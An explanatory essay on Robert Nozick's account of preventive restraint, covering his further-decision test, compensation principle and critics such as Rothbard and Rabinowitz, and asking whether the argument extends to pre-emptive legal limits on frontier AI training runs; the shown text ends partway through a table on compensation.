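# Nozick on restraining dangerous people, and whether his argument protects AI developers

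## What is preventive restraint, and what does Nozick assume when he discusses it?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the name "preventive restraint" to any restriction on individuals meant to lower the risk that they will violate other people's rights. In the plainest case, a court confines a man who has never attacked anyone, because experts predict that he will. In a newer, similar case, a government forbids a company to start a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, because the model might be dangerous. Neither the man nor the company has harmed anyone, and perhaps neither ever would, but in both cases the authorities use or threaten force because of a prediction. These cases raise the questions of whether a prediction can ever justify force, and whether an argument for freeing the man would also apply to the company.

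Nozick wrote about people, not AI developers, so anyone who applies his argument to developers has to defend each step of the extension. He concluded that preventive restraint is rarely, if ever, legitimate (p. 144), but he discussed it for only five pages (pp. 142–146), at the end of Part I, which mainly aims to show that a state can exist without violating anybody's rights. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, pointed out that Nozick's formal list of principles of justice does not explicitly mention prevention, and had to add it. The discussion depends on what the book has already said about rights, risk and the state, and is hard to follow without it.

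### Rights, borders and the minimal state

The book opens with the claim that individuals have rights, and that no person or group may do certain things to them without violating those rights (p. ix). *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that these rights are negative, meaning that they forbid killing, assault or theft but do not entitle anyone to help. Nozick calls them side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Someone else might treat respect for rights as the goal and try to minimize the total number of violations. Nozick considers a case in which a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town, and punishing an innocent man would calm it (pp. 28–29). Someone trying to minimize violations should punish him, but if his rights are side constraints, nobody may. Nozick's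 reason is that people are separate, each with one life, and no larger social being gains when one person loses for the sake of others (pp. 32–33).

This rules out the easiest argument for confining the man in the opening example, that it would take one person's liberty but might save several lives. On Nozick's terms, that benefit can't justify violating his rights, so anyone who wants to confine him has to show that confinement wouldn't violate them.

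In a footnote on page 30, Nozick asks whether constraints may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question. Vallentyne therefore describes the rights as near-absolute, and doubts that Nozick has justified even this claim. The separateness of persons is a good reason to think that people have strong rights, but strong rights might still be outweighed by the rights of others. For instance, it may be permissible to take someone's gun without asking in order to protect ten innocent people from a murderer. This seems right, and it makes Nozick's case against restraint weaker from the start for readers who think rights can be outweighed in this way.

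Nozick pictures a person's rights as a line around that person (p. 57). An act that intrudes on someone's body or property crosses the line and is a border crossing. Consent opens the border (p. 58), so a surgeon who operates on a willing patient crosses it without violating the patient's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, therefore insists on distinguishing border crossings from rights violations. People dispute whether a crossing without consent always violates a right. Warren says it does, with a few caveats, and so did the economist Murray Rothbard, the anarchist whose arguments provoked Part I of Nozick's book. Nozick says it doesn't, and his whole treatment of risk depends on that answer.

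Nozick thinks the minimal state is the only kind of state anyone can justify. It only protects people against force, theft and fraud, and enforces contracts (p. ix). To show how it could arise without wrongdoing, he imagines people with no government who hire private agencies to protect them, until one agency dominates a territory. A few independents don't join and insist on punishing wrongs themselves, perhaps by hopeless methods such as reading tea leaves (p. 88). The dominant agency stops them from using those methods on its clients, gives the independents protection in return, and so becomes a minimal state. It does not have to show that an independent has accused the wrong person, because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* stresses, the riskiness of the procedure is reason enough to stop it.

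So Nozick's own state rests on stopping people for what they might do. The agency's powers are only the sum of the rights that its individual clients hand over, and people gain no new rights by forming a group (p. 89). If officials may stop a dangerous act, then a private person must already have been entitled to stop it. Nozick never applied this to AI, but it would mean that a government may halt a training run only if the people whom the run endangers already had a right to halt it.

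### Prohibiting an act, or charging for it afterwards

Nozick lists three ways to treat an act that might cross somebody's border (pp. 75–76). Others may prohibit the act and punish whoever does it, even if it harms nobody. They may allow it, provided the agent compensates the people whose borders it actually crosses. Or they may allow it, provided the agent compensates everyone it put at risk, whether or not they were hurt. Full compensation leaves a person no worse off than if the act had never happened (p. 57).

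Although Nozick treats rights as constraints, he asks why anyone should ever prohibit an act when the agent could pay for it, and he gives several answers. Nobody can compensate a dead victim. A rule of "cross now, pay later" also gives the whole profit to the person who crosses, whereas a bargain struck beforehand would have divided it (pp. 63–65). The answer he finds most interesting is fear. Suppose a stranger says that he may break your arm next month, and that he will pay you $2,000, the full price of the injury, if he does. Most people would spend the month afraid (p. 66), but they would not feel that way about someone who might borrow their car on the same terms. If a system allowed assault at a price, people who were never attacked would be afraid too, and there would be no particular attacker to compensate them. Nozick asks whether this argument is too utilitarian for him to use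 (p. 69). It does look utilitarian, because it justifies forbidding an act by the effects of a general policy of allowing it.

Risk is harder, because a risky act may cross no border. Nozick considers forbidding any act whose expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, reaches some fixed value, but he cannot find the value (pp. 74–75). In the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny or a pin already violates a right, so no amount of harm is too small to count. But if the limit were a penny, it would rule out a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a million-dollar house. The expected harm is a dollar, a hundred times the limit, and ordinary life is full of such chances. A higher limit looks arbitrary. Nozick admits that nobody has produced a satisfactory theory of where to draw the line, and he continues his argument without one.

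Nozick instead places a condition on prohibition, which he calls the principle of compensation. People who forbid an action that only might harm others, in order to be safer themselves, must compensate those they forbid for the disadvantages the ban imposes (pp. 82–83). For example, forbidding an epileptic to drive may make the roads safer, but he might never have hurt anyone, and the ban seriously disadvantages him in a society built around cars (pp. 78–79). Nozick concedes that he has left the principle "somewhat fuzzy" (p. 87).

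Libertarian critics thought that Nozick had conceded far too much. Rothbard, whom Warren quotes with sympathy, held that once people may use force against merely "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". Warren would instead draw the line between starting to cross a border and making a crossing more likely. An armed robber who is trying to get into a house has started to cross one, while a group of known robbers who meet for pizza have not, even if their meeting makes a robbery more likely. The distinction is attractive, but Warren admits in a footnote that it would not obviously support bans on drunk driving or on dangerous science experiments. The philosopher Eric Mack had raised a similar case in Reason's *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, an early review that shares the book's title. A man runs a machine on his own land that, as far as anyone can tell, probably will not explode, but would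 destroy the whole neighbourhood if it did. He is attacking nobody, so Warren's distinction offers little guidance on whether the neighbours may stop him. Nozick's approach at least gives them a way to do so, though it does not specify how much risk is too much.

### What the term covers

Nozick begins with preventive detention, which is imprisoning someone because others predict that he is significantly more likely than normal to commit a crime, rather than for a crime he has already committed (p. 142). His past crimes may be part of the evidence for the prediction. Nozick uses the broader term "preventive restraint" for all restrictions on individuals that lower the risk "that they will violate others' rights". Examples include requiring certain people to report to an official once a week, as if on parole, banning certain people from certain places at certain hours, and gun control laws.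 A gun law can count as preventive restraint even when it applies to a whole population and nobody has predicted anything about any particular member.

In a brief parenthesis, Nozick excludes laws against publishing the plans of bank alarm systems from preventive restraint. He does not say why, but the wording of the definition suggests a reason. It concerns restrictions on people to stop *them* from violating rights, and the person who publishes the plans is not the one who will rob the bank. If that reading is correct, the term covers only laws that restrict a person because of what that same person may go on to do.

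Nozick does not think preventive restraint is unjust merely because it comes before any harm and may fall on people who would have done none. His own minimal state forbids private punishment on the same preventive grounds. He therefore needs a difference between locking up a predicted attacker and stopping a private punisher who relies on tea leaves, and he says he does not know whether there is one as far as justice is concerned (pp. 142–143). He tentatively suggests that it may matter whether the harm still depends on a wrong decision that the person has not yet made.

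### Training runs and the limits on them

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The parameters start out more or less random. The training program uses them to predict, say, the next word of a text, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this, often for weeks or months, on many thousands of chips. In later stages the model usually attempts tasks, and the program strengthens whatever scored well. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand, and developers discover many of them only by testing the model after the parameters have taken shape. This is a large part of why some people want a say before a run begins.

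Frontier developers are the companies and institutes, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. A pre-emptive limit is a legal restriction on how they train, test or release an AI system, and it applies before the system has harmed anyone.

Such limits come in several forms. A cap forbids every training run above a certain size. Lawmakers can express the size as a compute threshold, which is a number of arithmetic operations, such as 10^26. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about four months to do that many. A licence allows large runs only after an authority has approved each run or the developer. A mandatory audit requires the developer to let outsiders inspect its models and precautions, and the law may delay a release until they have reported. A court order stops one run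 or release after somebody has presented evidence about it to a judge. A moratorium stops everybody from doing a whole class of work, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

In Nozick's terms, a cap or a licence is a prohibition, because a developer who ignores it faces a penalty even if the model never hurts anyone. Ordinary liability lets the training run go ahead and makes the developer pay afterwards for any damage the model does. A duty to carry insurance is partly a prohibition, even though it takes the form of a payment, because, as Nozick noticed (p. 78), people who can't afford insurance can be punished for acts that harm nobody.

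Whether a limit is also preventive restraint in Nozick's sense depends on whose wrongdoing it guards against. A limit on a developer's own recklessness fits his definition fairly well, but one aimed at strangers who might misuse a model after its release looks more like the law about alarm plans. Some people also fear that a model will do damage that no human chose, and a definition about individuals and their violations does not clearly cover that case.

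## Why is a high probability of harm not enough, on Nozick's view?

Nozick's suggestion about wrong decisions that a person has not yet made comes from an earlier passage in the same chapter, headed "Preemptive Attack" (pp. 126–130), where he addresses a problem about protective agencies. The libertarian anarchists he was answering thought that no state could keep people from using a rival service without starting the violence itself. As Warren recounts, Roy Childs had made this argument to the novelist Ayn Rand in a 1969 open letter. A government must either initiate force by shutting down a peaceful competitor or let it operate and be just one firm among several. Nozick's answer relied on the risk of unreliable punishment, but a rival agency that is gaining clients is also risky, since it may one day use its strength to attack. If risk justifies banning the tea leaves, it seems to justify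 forbidding people to join the rival too, and then Nozick's argument would justify far more force than he wants (p. 129).

### Two countries with the same odds

Nozick uses the example of war. According to the usual doctrine, country X may strike first if country Y is about to attack, or if Y has announced that it will attack once its forces are ready and expects them to be ready soon. X may not go to war merely because Y is getting stronger and, given how countries behave, might well attack later. The natural explanation is that an attack is much more likely in the situations where X may strike first.

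Nozick argues against this explanation by holding the probability fixed. Suppose that experts from neutral countries put the chance that a growing Y will attack X within ten years at 0.5, 0.2 or 0.05. Now imagine a different Y, whose laboratories have just produced a weapon that has exactly that chance of conquering X and otherwise does nothing. Y has committed itself to using the weapon within a week, and the countdown has begun. Nozick says that X may attack this second Y in self-defence, or threaten to attack unless Y dismantles the weapon within two days (p. 126). X could even defend itself if Y were spinning a roulette wheel with a 0.025 chance of inflicting the damage of a war. But X may not attack the growing Y, even when the probability is the same as the weapon's. Although Nozick doesn't draw the comparison, his figures imply that X must put up with a 0.5 chance of attack from a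 growing neighbour but may use force against a danger one-twentieth as likely.

Nozick's argument is not defeated by the objection that no expert can estimate the probability of a government's future choices. Rothbard comes close to this objection in Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a chapter from his book *The Ethics of Liberty*. He thinks people can measure risk only where events are random, uniform and repeated very many times, as with a roulette wheel. If he is right, there is no 0.2 chance that Y will decide to attack, and probably no such figure for a weapon that nobody has ever used. But Nozick needs to claim only that the verdicts would still differ if the chances were equal. Anyone who shares his verdicts then has to explain the difference by something other than probability, though someone who would let X attack the growing Y at a probability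 of 0.5 has no reason to follow him.

The two cases also differ in timing. One danger is a week away and the other may be ten years away, so someone who thinks imminence is what matters could accept both verdicts and explain them by timing. But if Y had set a weapon to go off in ten years and nobody could stop it after today, most people would probably let X act today, which supports Nozick's explanation over the one based on imminence.

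### The further-decision test

Nozick's answer depends on whether the harm, if it comes, would follow from what Y has already done or would require another choice by Y (p. 127). Once Y has spun the wheel, any damage that follows is Y's doing, because Y need do nothing more to cause it. A Y that is growing stronger and has bought tanks must still choose to use them before it conquers anyone. Its growth puts it in a better position to attack and may make it more likely to decide to, but it hasn't decided yet.

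He then proposes, with a "perhaps", a principle that this report calls the "further-decision test". If an act is harmless unless the same agent later makes a major decision to do wrong, the act isn't wrong in itself and others may not prohibit it. The test is whether the act would still be wrong if the agent were "fixed unalterably" against the later decision. A Y that would never attack could build tanks for years without endangering anyone, but once Y had spun the wheel, X would be in danger even if Y never made another bad decision.

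For Nozick, probability matters only for acts that can lead to harm without a further wrong decision. Others may prohibit such an act if it is likely enough to lead to a dangerous border crossing. They may not prohibit an act that would lead to harm only through a further wrong decision, however likely that harm is.

This gives Nozick the distinction he needed between private punishers and people who join a rival agency. A private punisher who acts on a reading of tea leaves can hurt an innocent person without making any further wrong decision, but people who join a rival agency hurt nobody unless they or their agency later decide to.

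The one exception is that others may prohibit an otherwise innocent act when it is a planned prelude, a step in a wrong that the agent has already decided to commit. This would explain why X may attack a Y that has announced its intention to attack. That Y is building tanks in order to attack, even if they are identical to the tanks of a Y that is merely growing.

Even an agent who has decided can usually change his mind, and Y could call off the countdown on any day of the week. In a footnote on page 127, Nozick groups such cases with the roulette wheel, because once a process is under way, the harm may depend on the agent's reaffirming an old decision but not on his making a significant new one. He concedes that the line between punishing an agent for a forbidden act and preventing the harm in advance "wobbles" here. If X bombs the launch site on Wednesday, it could be punishing Y or preventing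 the harm.

Nozick offers three versions of the principle (p. 128). The strictest lets others prohibit an agent only from passing the last clear point at which he could reverse the last wrong decision that the harm requires. A looser version lets them prohibit that decision itself. The loosest lets them prohibit any wrong decision, any action that carries it out, and any dangerous act that needs no further wrong decision. Nozick doesn't choose between the three, because even the loosest protects people who join a rival agency.

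All this concerns the agent's own later decisions. Nozick notices that his first wording would also protect acts that help other people do wrong, such as publishing the plans of bank alarms, and he leaves open whether it should. But he rejects the idea that another person's free choice always clears the person who encouraged it of responsibility. He suggests that this idea assumes a fixed amount of responsibility, all of which goes to the person who finally acts. Responsibility, he says, is not a bucket that holds less after somebody has taken a share (p. 130). If two people commit a murder together, each may receive the full sentence a lone murderer would get. So a man who has done his part by talking his friend into a robbery, and no longer controls what happens, may be fully responsible even though the friend could have refused.

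### Whisky and car keys

The following example illustrates Nozick's view, though it is not his own. Ruth buys a bottle of whisky. Given her past, suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that she will get drunk on it, drive, and injure somebody. Her neighbour Tom has already finished his bottle and is pulling out of his driveway, with the same chance of injuring somebody on this trip. On Nozick's view, the police may stop Tom if that risk is high enough, but they may not take Ruth's bottle. Ruth's purchase would be harmless if she were certain never to drive after drinking, whereas Tom may hit a cyclist even while trying to drive as well as he can.

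Suppose Ruth is buying the whisky because she has bet a friend that she can drive home after drinking half of it. She has already made the wrong decision, so the purchase is a planned prelude, and on the loosest version the police may stop her in the shop. The middle version protects the purchase if taking the keys would be a fresh decision, because the decision in the shop is then not the last wrong one. On the strictest version the police have to wait at least until she drives off. They may have to wait even longer if the relevant wrong is the injury rather than the drunk driving itself, because a drunk driver can pull over at almost any moment before a crash. This would leave very little of the law against drunk driving, which is a good reason to prefer the loosest version. Only that version comfortably fits the planned-prelude exception, although Nozick says he made his summary of the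 principle ambiguous on purpose, to cover the strong and weak forms (p. 129).

Rothbard used a very similar case against Nozick. In the Mises Daily chapter, he points out that people commit more crimes and drive more carelessly when they have been drinking. If risk can justify force, he asks, why not ban alcohol and compensate drinkers with free grape juice? Rothbard thinks the only answer is to forbid force against anyone who isn't directly engaged in an overt act of aggression. The further-decision test gives Nozick another answer, at least for people who buy alcohol or drink moderately. It helps less with a man who reliably loses control after his fifth glass. If he can't make a real decision after that, then drinking the fifth glass is his last decision, and the test no longer clearly protects it.

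A more practical difficulty is that other people can't see plans. The police can't tell whether Ruth has made a bet, and X may not know whether Y has secretly decided to attack. They would have to rely on probability as evidence of a plan. An estimate of 0.5 could mean that Y has an even chance of deciding to attack some day, or that there is an even chance it has decided already. Only the second is evidence of a planned prelude, and Nozick doesn't say how much of this evidence X would need. He does say, in discussing punishment, that if a person knows an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain condition holds, he may not do it without ascertaining, from the best feasible position, that the condition holds (pp. 106–107). Nozick doesn't extend this rule to pre-emptive attack, but if he had, an even chance of a secret plan would presumably not be enough.

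### Waiting until it is too late

Nozick raises an objection to his own view (p. 128). Suppose that group A watches group B build up its protective agency. A may resist only once B decides to do wrong, and by then B may be too strong to resist. A right of self-defence seems worth little if it starts only after defence has become hopeless. Nozick replies that if the early stages of the build-up don't commit B to any later wrong, and B has good, non-aggressive reasons for them, it is "not absurd" to hold that A may not interfere, even though A will be weaker as a result.

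This modest reply can be strengthened. B may be arming because it is afraid of A. If growing strength justified an attack, B could use the same argument to attack A first. Nozick notes this symmetry earlier (p. 125) but doesn't rely on it, because each side knows its own intentions better than the other's and so may sincerely believe that its case is different. He also sees how governments might abuse a right to disarm their neighbours. In an endnote, he imagines a country that forbids another to arm, annexes it, and then claims that its protection is the compensation it owes. He leaves it as an exercise for the reader to explain why this is no excuse (p. 342).

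Still, the reply is much less convincing when the possible harm is very large. If B robs a few of A's clients, they can seek redress afterwards, but if B kills all of them, nobody will be left to seek it. The further-decision test does not account for this difference, so it gives the same protection to a Y that might raid a border village and a Y that might exterminate the people of X. Anyone who finds this intolerable has to return to the question of whether rights give way in a catastrophe, which Nozick mostly set aside.

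### Chance, choice and carelessness

X faces the same danger from a 0.2 chance of conquest whether it comes from a machine's spinning wheel or from Y's cabinet. One possible reason to treat the two cases differently is that Y still has a choice to make, and choices respond to what other people do. X can warn Y, bargain with it or promise to retaliate, but none of this affects the wheel. However, this is mainly a reason to try warnings first, and it loses its force if Y is plainly going to ignore them.

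A better reason is that the test leaves people in control of whether others may use force against them. If predictions alone justified force, a person who had done and intended nothing wrong could lose his liberty because he resembled people who had behaved badly. Under the further-decision test, he can avoid this by never deciding to do wrong, as long as he also avoids acts that are dangerous in themselves. This reason holds even when the predictions are very good, because someone with a 0.99 chance of committing an assault can still avoid becoming liable to force by not committing it. The drawback is that if he does commit it, his victims are harmed because he was left free to choose. The test also has the strange result that neighbours may stop a well-meaning inventor whose machine has a small chance of exploding, but must leave alone a man who hates them and has an even chance of deciding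 to burn their houses down.

It isn't always clear what counts as a new decision, either. A professional burglar may not have chosen his next house, but he decided long ago to live by burglary. His next job could involve a new wrong decision or just reaffirm the old one, and Nozick doesn't settle which in his footnote. The test is uncertain in the same way when Nozick applies it to preventive detention.

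Negligence is another hard case, because many accidents involve no decision to do wrong. Suppose a man keeps a tiger in his garden, and each year there is a 5% chance that he will forget to lock the gate. If forgetting counts as a wrong decision, keeping the tiger is harmless unless he later makes one, and the neighbours have to wait until he leaves the gate open. If it doesn't count, keeping the tiger can lead to harm without any further wrong decision, and they may forbid it now if the risk is high enough. So the more kinds of failure count as wrong decisions, the more dangerous activities the test protects from prohibition.

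Nozick's wording favours the narrow reading. He writes of a "major decision to commit wrong" and of "significant new decisions" (p. 127), and forgetting to lock a gate is neither. A harder case is an owner who knows that the lock is broken and puts off repairing it to save money. He makes a bad decision, but he hasn't decided to harm anyone in the way that a robber has. Anyone extending the test to AI developers has to settle this point, since a training run might do harm through a mistake that nobody decided to make.

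Nozick says that he hasn't supplied the theory that would explain why the distinction matters, and that looking for one would quickly lead to "fundamental questions" (p. 129). He needed only to show that his argument for the minimal state doesn't also justify forbidding people to join a rival agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he neither tried to develop the book's views further nor responded to its many critics. So most of the case for the test, including the argument about control, has to come from other people.

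### Rabinowitz on risks that add up

For acts that could cause harm without a further wrong decision, the question is how much risk justifies a ban, and on what terms. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) argued that Nozick's answer is "radically mistaken". He objects to the principle of compensation as Nozick applies it to people who create risks while doing something legitimate, such as driving a car or running a factory. He thinks that nothing like this principle will work, because it depends on two assumptions that Nozick never defends. One is that officials may use force only where a private person acting alone could. The other is that people must judge each risky act by itself, without counting the risks that others are creating at the same time. Rabinowitz also reports Nozick's distinction between harms that depend on a later decision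 and harms that don't, but he does not attack it.

His best example concerns the second assumption. One man owns several factories that together endanger his neighbours so much that they live in fear. The neighbours may order him to reduce the risk or close down. He then sells each factory to a different buyer. The neighbours face the same danger as before, but they lose their protection because no single owner now creates enough danger to justify a prohibition. Nozick knew that small risks could add up in this way. He thought people might agree to limit them, but saw that each person would do better by staying out of the agreement while everyone else kept to it. Rabinowitz would let the community impose the limits on those who refuse to agree.

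The compensation rule also makes how much risk a person may impose depend partly on how much money he has, which is hard to accept. Nozick says that people too poor to compensate fully those they restrain need pay only until both sides are about equally badly off. So if very poor people move in beside a dangerous factory, they may close it and owe the owner nothing, even if he loses a fortune. But if poor people open the factory, richer neighbours who want to close it must pay enough to lift the owners out of their disadvantaged position. That would be so expensive that the neighbours will probably live with the danger until the factory has made its owners comfortable, and then close it without paying.

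Rabinowitz considers and rejects five arguments that Nozick might give for the two assumptions. The most tempting is that judging acts one at a time leaves people free to do more. Rabinowitz replies that it also exposes them to more danger from one another, and that people who are afraid of being hurt get less value from their freedom. He adds that Nozick seems to abandon both assumptions elsewhere in the book. If someone bought up all the world's drinkable water in many separate purchases, Nozick would not accept the result, even though no single purchase was objectionable.

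In place of Nozick's rule, Rabinowitz suggests that a community should judge its public rules about risk by their results. The rules should keep everyone's risk below a specified level and compensate both those who get hurt and those whom a ban disadvantages. Among rules that meet these conditions, the best is the one that does the most good overall. He wants fair procedures, in which everyone has a say, to determine who makes the rules. Without such procedures, he fears, people's rights would reflect their bargaining power. For example, a long-established protective agency could tell its Catholic clients to give up their religion or lose its protection, and on Nozick's view they would have no grounds for complaint.

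The factories example is very difficult for Nozick to answer. It can also be extended to the further-decision test, although Rabinowitz doesn't do this. Suppose that twenty countries are arming for respectable defensive reasons, and that each has a 0.05 chance of starting a war in the next ten years. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them starts a war is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.64. The test protects all of them because it applies to each agent separately. Rabinowitz's approach would at least allow a common rule about arms. But if the community judged such rules only by their results, it might also ban Ruth's whisky, so it would still need to decide whether a wrong that somebody has not yet chosen to commit should count as a risk.

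## When may a dangerous person be restrained, and what is owed to them?

Nozick applies these ideas to dangerous people at the end of the chapter, under the heading "Preventive Restraint" (pp. 142–146). His own ban on private punishers is preventive, so he can't object to preventive restraint merely on the grounds that the restrained person might never have hurt anyone. He thinks the same is true of anyone who defends a legal system that stops people from taking justice into their own hands (p. 142).

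An endnote qualifies this (p. 344). Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, had reminded Nozick that there might be a reason unrelated to prevention for banning private justice. If such a reason held up, a person could condemn all preventive restraint without condemning the law itself. Dershowitz had been writing about preventive detention since the late 1960s, according to Federman's *The Preventive State*, a review of Dershowitz's 2025 book of the same name.

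Nozick doesn't give the reason, but he comes close to one a few pages earlier. He says that an offender may deserve punishment but doesn't owe it to his victim in particular, so perhaps everyone concerned has to act jointly in punishing him (pp. 138–140). On that view, someone who punishes an offender alone does wrong even if he is certain to punish the right person, because he acts without the others. This argument would help other people more than it helps Nozick, who says his own case for the ban rests on people's ignorance and uncertainty (pp. 140–141). He is therefore committed to allowing some prevention, and has to say which kinds.

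### People and mechanisms

Nozick suggests, again with a "perhaps", that the further-decision test be applied to people. If others view someone as incapable of making a future decision, and merely as a mechanism already set going, then restraining him "possibly will seem legitimate" (p. 143) on the same grounds as the ban on private justice. The restrainers would have to compensate him, and other considerations might still rule the restraint out. But if the evil that people fear depends on a wrong decision he has not yet made, they may not restrain him.

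A man with a sleep disorder might get up several nights a month and, still asleep, attack whoever is in the house, without ever deciding to hurt anyone. On Nozick's suggestion, his housemates may probably lock his bedroom door at night if they compensate him for any disadvantage this causes. His brother is awake when he hits people and has served a sentence for each assault. Nobody may lock the brother in for what he might do next, even if he is the more dangerous brother.

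Nozick then adds, in brackets and with a question mark, people who are incapable of deciding *against* acting wrongly. The sleepwalker decides nothing, but a man with an overwhelming urge to start fires picks the building, buys the petrol and waits until dark. He makes many decisions, though perhaps he can't decide against starting the fire. Very few people are like the sleepwalker, but a great many offenders say they couldn't help it, so how many people the exception covers depends mostly on whether it includes this second group, which Nozick left as a question.

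Nozick also writes about how people are "viewed". Read literally, this would let an official lock up every burglar in town just by viewing burglars as lacking the capacity. Nozick can hardly have meant that, since a person's rights would then depend on someone else's opinion of him. A more sensible reading is that the person must really lack the capacity, and that whoever restrains him must have good evidence of it.

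Nozick admits that he does not know whether justice draws this distinction at all. He sounds firmer about forbidding restraint than about permitting it, but the prohibition can be no firmer than the further-decision test it rests on, which is tentative. In a footnote he asks whether the prohibition would hold even if the restrainers paid the person enough to leave him at least as well off as he would have been in freedom (p. 143), but he doesn't answer. Someone who takes side constraints seriously would presumably say that it does, because even a generous payment is not consent. But Nozick allows payment to replace consent in some other cases, so he could have answered either way.

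### What the public owes

Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who permissibly restrain someone must still compensate him for the disadvantages this causes, which usually amount to less than everything he loses. A manufacturer whose neighbours forbid him to use a cheap but explosive process loses money. But if he has other profitable ways to work, he isn't disadvantaged compared with people in a normal situation, and his neighbours owe him nothing (pp. 82–83). The epileptic who is forbidden to drive is disadvantaged, and his compensation might be the cost of taxis.

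Minor restraints require little compensation. A man who has to report to an official once a week loses an hour and a bus fare, and Nozick thinks the public should perhaps cover such losses even when they don't amount to a disadvantage. Curfews, and restrictions on what particular people may do, would require much more compensation. Detention hampers a person in nearly everything that other people do, and Nozick thinks it would be almost impossible to compensate for (p. 143).

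Nozick can imagine only one way to compensate people for being detained as dangerous. The public might set aside a pleasant area, fenced and guarded, with resort hotels and recreational facilities, for people whom experts predict to be highly dangerous (pp. 143–144). It might charge residents up to what they normally paid for rent and food, but not if detention stopped them from earning about as much as before, since the fee would then use up their savings. He suggests that the place is more than luxurious enough when numbers of people outside try to get sent there. In a footnote he adds that somewhat less might do, because only disadvantages have to be made good, but these are very hard to estimate for a change as drastic as detention. Perhaps the public can be confident that it has done enough only when the place attracts at least some volunteers.

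This measure is flawed because the first volunteers will be people with little to lose. A warm room and three meals could attract someone who sleeps in a doorway, and still leave a detained mother of three far worse off than she was at home. Nozick mentions that removal from society would disadvantage some people more than others, but he sets this aside as one of several details. He also wonders whether sending someone to live among so many dangerous people violates that person's rights, and whether extra luxury could make up for the extra danger. He insists that he isn't proposing resorts. He wants supporters of preventive detention to see what they would have to tolerate and pay for.

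The philosopher Saul Smilansky later imagined something very similar to argue against hard determinism, the view that all our actions have causes we didn't choose and that nobody therefore deserves blame or punishment. Kimberly Ferzan explained his argument in a 2011 review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work. On this view, society would still have to separate criminals from everyone else, but since they wouldn't deserve to suffer, it would have to keep them in something like a five-star hotel. Smilansky calls this "funishment". The nicer the hotels became, the more people would commit crimes to get in, leaving law-abiding taxpayers less safe and poorer. Smilansky concludes that hard determinism defeats itself in practice.

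Nozick's resort would be less likely to fail in this way. He would still punish people for the crimes they commit, so a robbery would lead to an ordinary prison. Anyone who wanted a place in the resort would have to convince the authorities that he couldn't make decisions, and scheming to get in would itself involve making one. A few might succeed. The cost is a greater obstacle, but Nozick regards it as an advantage because having to pay would discourage the public from restraining people. He condemns any scheme that doesn't provide adequate compensation. He says this requirement and the further-decision test together leave "little, if any, scope" for legitimate preventive restraint (p. 144).

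German law has moved a short way toward Nozick's position. In 2011 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that preventive detention is justifiable only if the state imposes no burden beyond the unavoidable loss of liberty. Conditions must be at a "marked distance" from those in prison, with therapy and a visible prospect of release. These requirements remove the extra hardships of prison, but they don't compensate detainees for the loss of liberty itself, which is the purpose of Nozick's resort.

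States usually pay compensation only when they have broken the law. DW's *Rights violation* reports that German courts extended a prisoner's detention in 2002, under a 1998 law, because they feared he might reoffend. He was released in 2009. He asked for some 300,000 euros, and the European Court of Human Rights ordered Germany to pay him around 31,000, or about 12 euros a day, for seven years of improper detention and his legal costs. Nozick would require far more, even from a state that had done nothing wrong.

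### Why the dangerous cannot name their price

Nozick rejects the idea of buying a dangerous person's agreement to stay indoors (p. 145), though this might seem fairer if the public has to pay anyway. The authorities could offer him money, and offer more if he refused. Nozick's objection reuses an argument he had made earlier about blackmail.

An ordinary purchase leaves both sides better off, but someone who pays a blackmailer to keep quiet gains nothing he wouldn't have had if the blackmailer had never existed. Nozick calls such an exchange unproductive (pp. 84–86). Paying a dangerous man to stay at home is similar, because the town gets only a lower chance of an attack he would have no right to make. If they bargained freely, he could demand a share of what his absence was worth to the town, and he could ask for more the more people feared him. He would also have a monopoly, because only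 he can sell the town his staying at home. Nozick therefore thinks the public may impose the restraint and pay only for the disadvantages it causes him.

Nozick notices an exception when the aim is only to bring the total danger below some level. Suppose that a hundred people each add the same small amount to a town's risk, and that the town would be safe enough with thirty of them restrained. It could ask for offers and pay the thirty who asked for the least to accept restraint. Nobody could demand a fortune, because seventy others might take his place. Nozick says only that the dangerous would then have a "somewhat less commanding" position in the market, but the example also suggests that if the town can get the safety it wants from volunteers at a reasonable price, it is hard to see why it should be allowed to use force.

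Even without a bargain, the public might owe the man nothing, or it might have to leave him no worse off overall. If people may restrain him because he is dangerous, they are only exercising a right, and nobody owes compensation for doing that. But he might have lived in freedom without hurting anyone, which suggests that they have no right to restrain him and should make good his whole loss if they do. Nozick had already said that this dilemma overlooks a third possibility, that people may have a right to forbid something *only provided* they compensate (p. 83). Many legal systems recognise rights of this kind, for example by letting a government take a field for a road only if it pays the owner.

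Nozick thinks paying for disadvantages is the correct position, not a compromise between two positions when we can't tell which is correct. He says it gives both considerations their proper weight, like two forces that pull an object in different directions and together move it in a third (p. 146). But physicists can calculate the combined effect of two forces because they know how strong each one is. Nozick doesn't say how strong his two considerations are, so he hasn't shown why the man should be compensated for his disadvantages and not, say, for half of everything he loses.

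Rabinowitz used his factory example to attack the rule for people too poor to pay even this. Nozick gives that rule in his last footnote on the subject (p. 146), where he applies it to a community of subsistence farmers. They must make their own position and the restrained person's about equivalent, and Nozick lists three things that "equivalent" might mean. Suppose we count only income, and a farmer grows 150 sacks of grain a year while his dangerous neighbour grows 100. Once confined, the neighbour grows none, so the two of them must live on 150.

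| Meaning of "equivalent" | Farmer keeps | Neighbour receives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both end up at the same level | 75 | 75 |
| Both lose the same amount | 100 | 50 |
| Both lose the same percentage | 90 | 60 |

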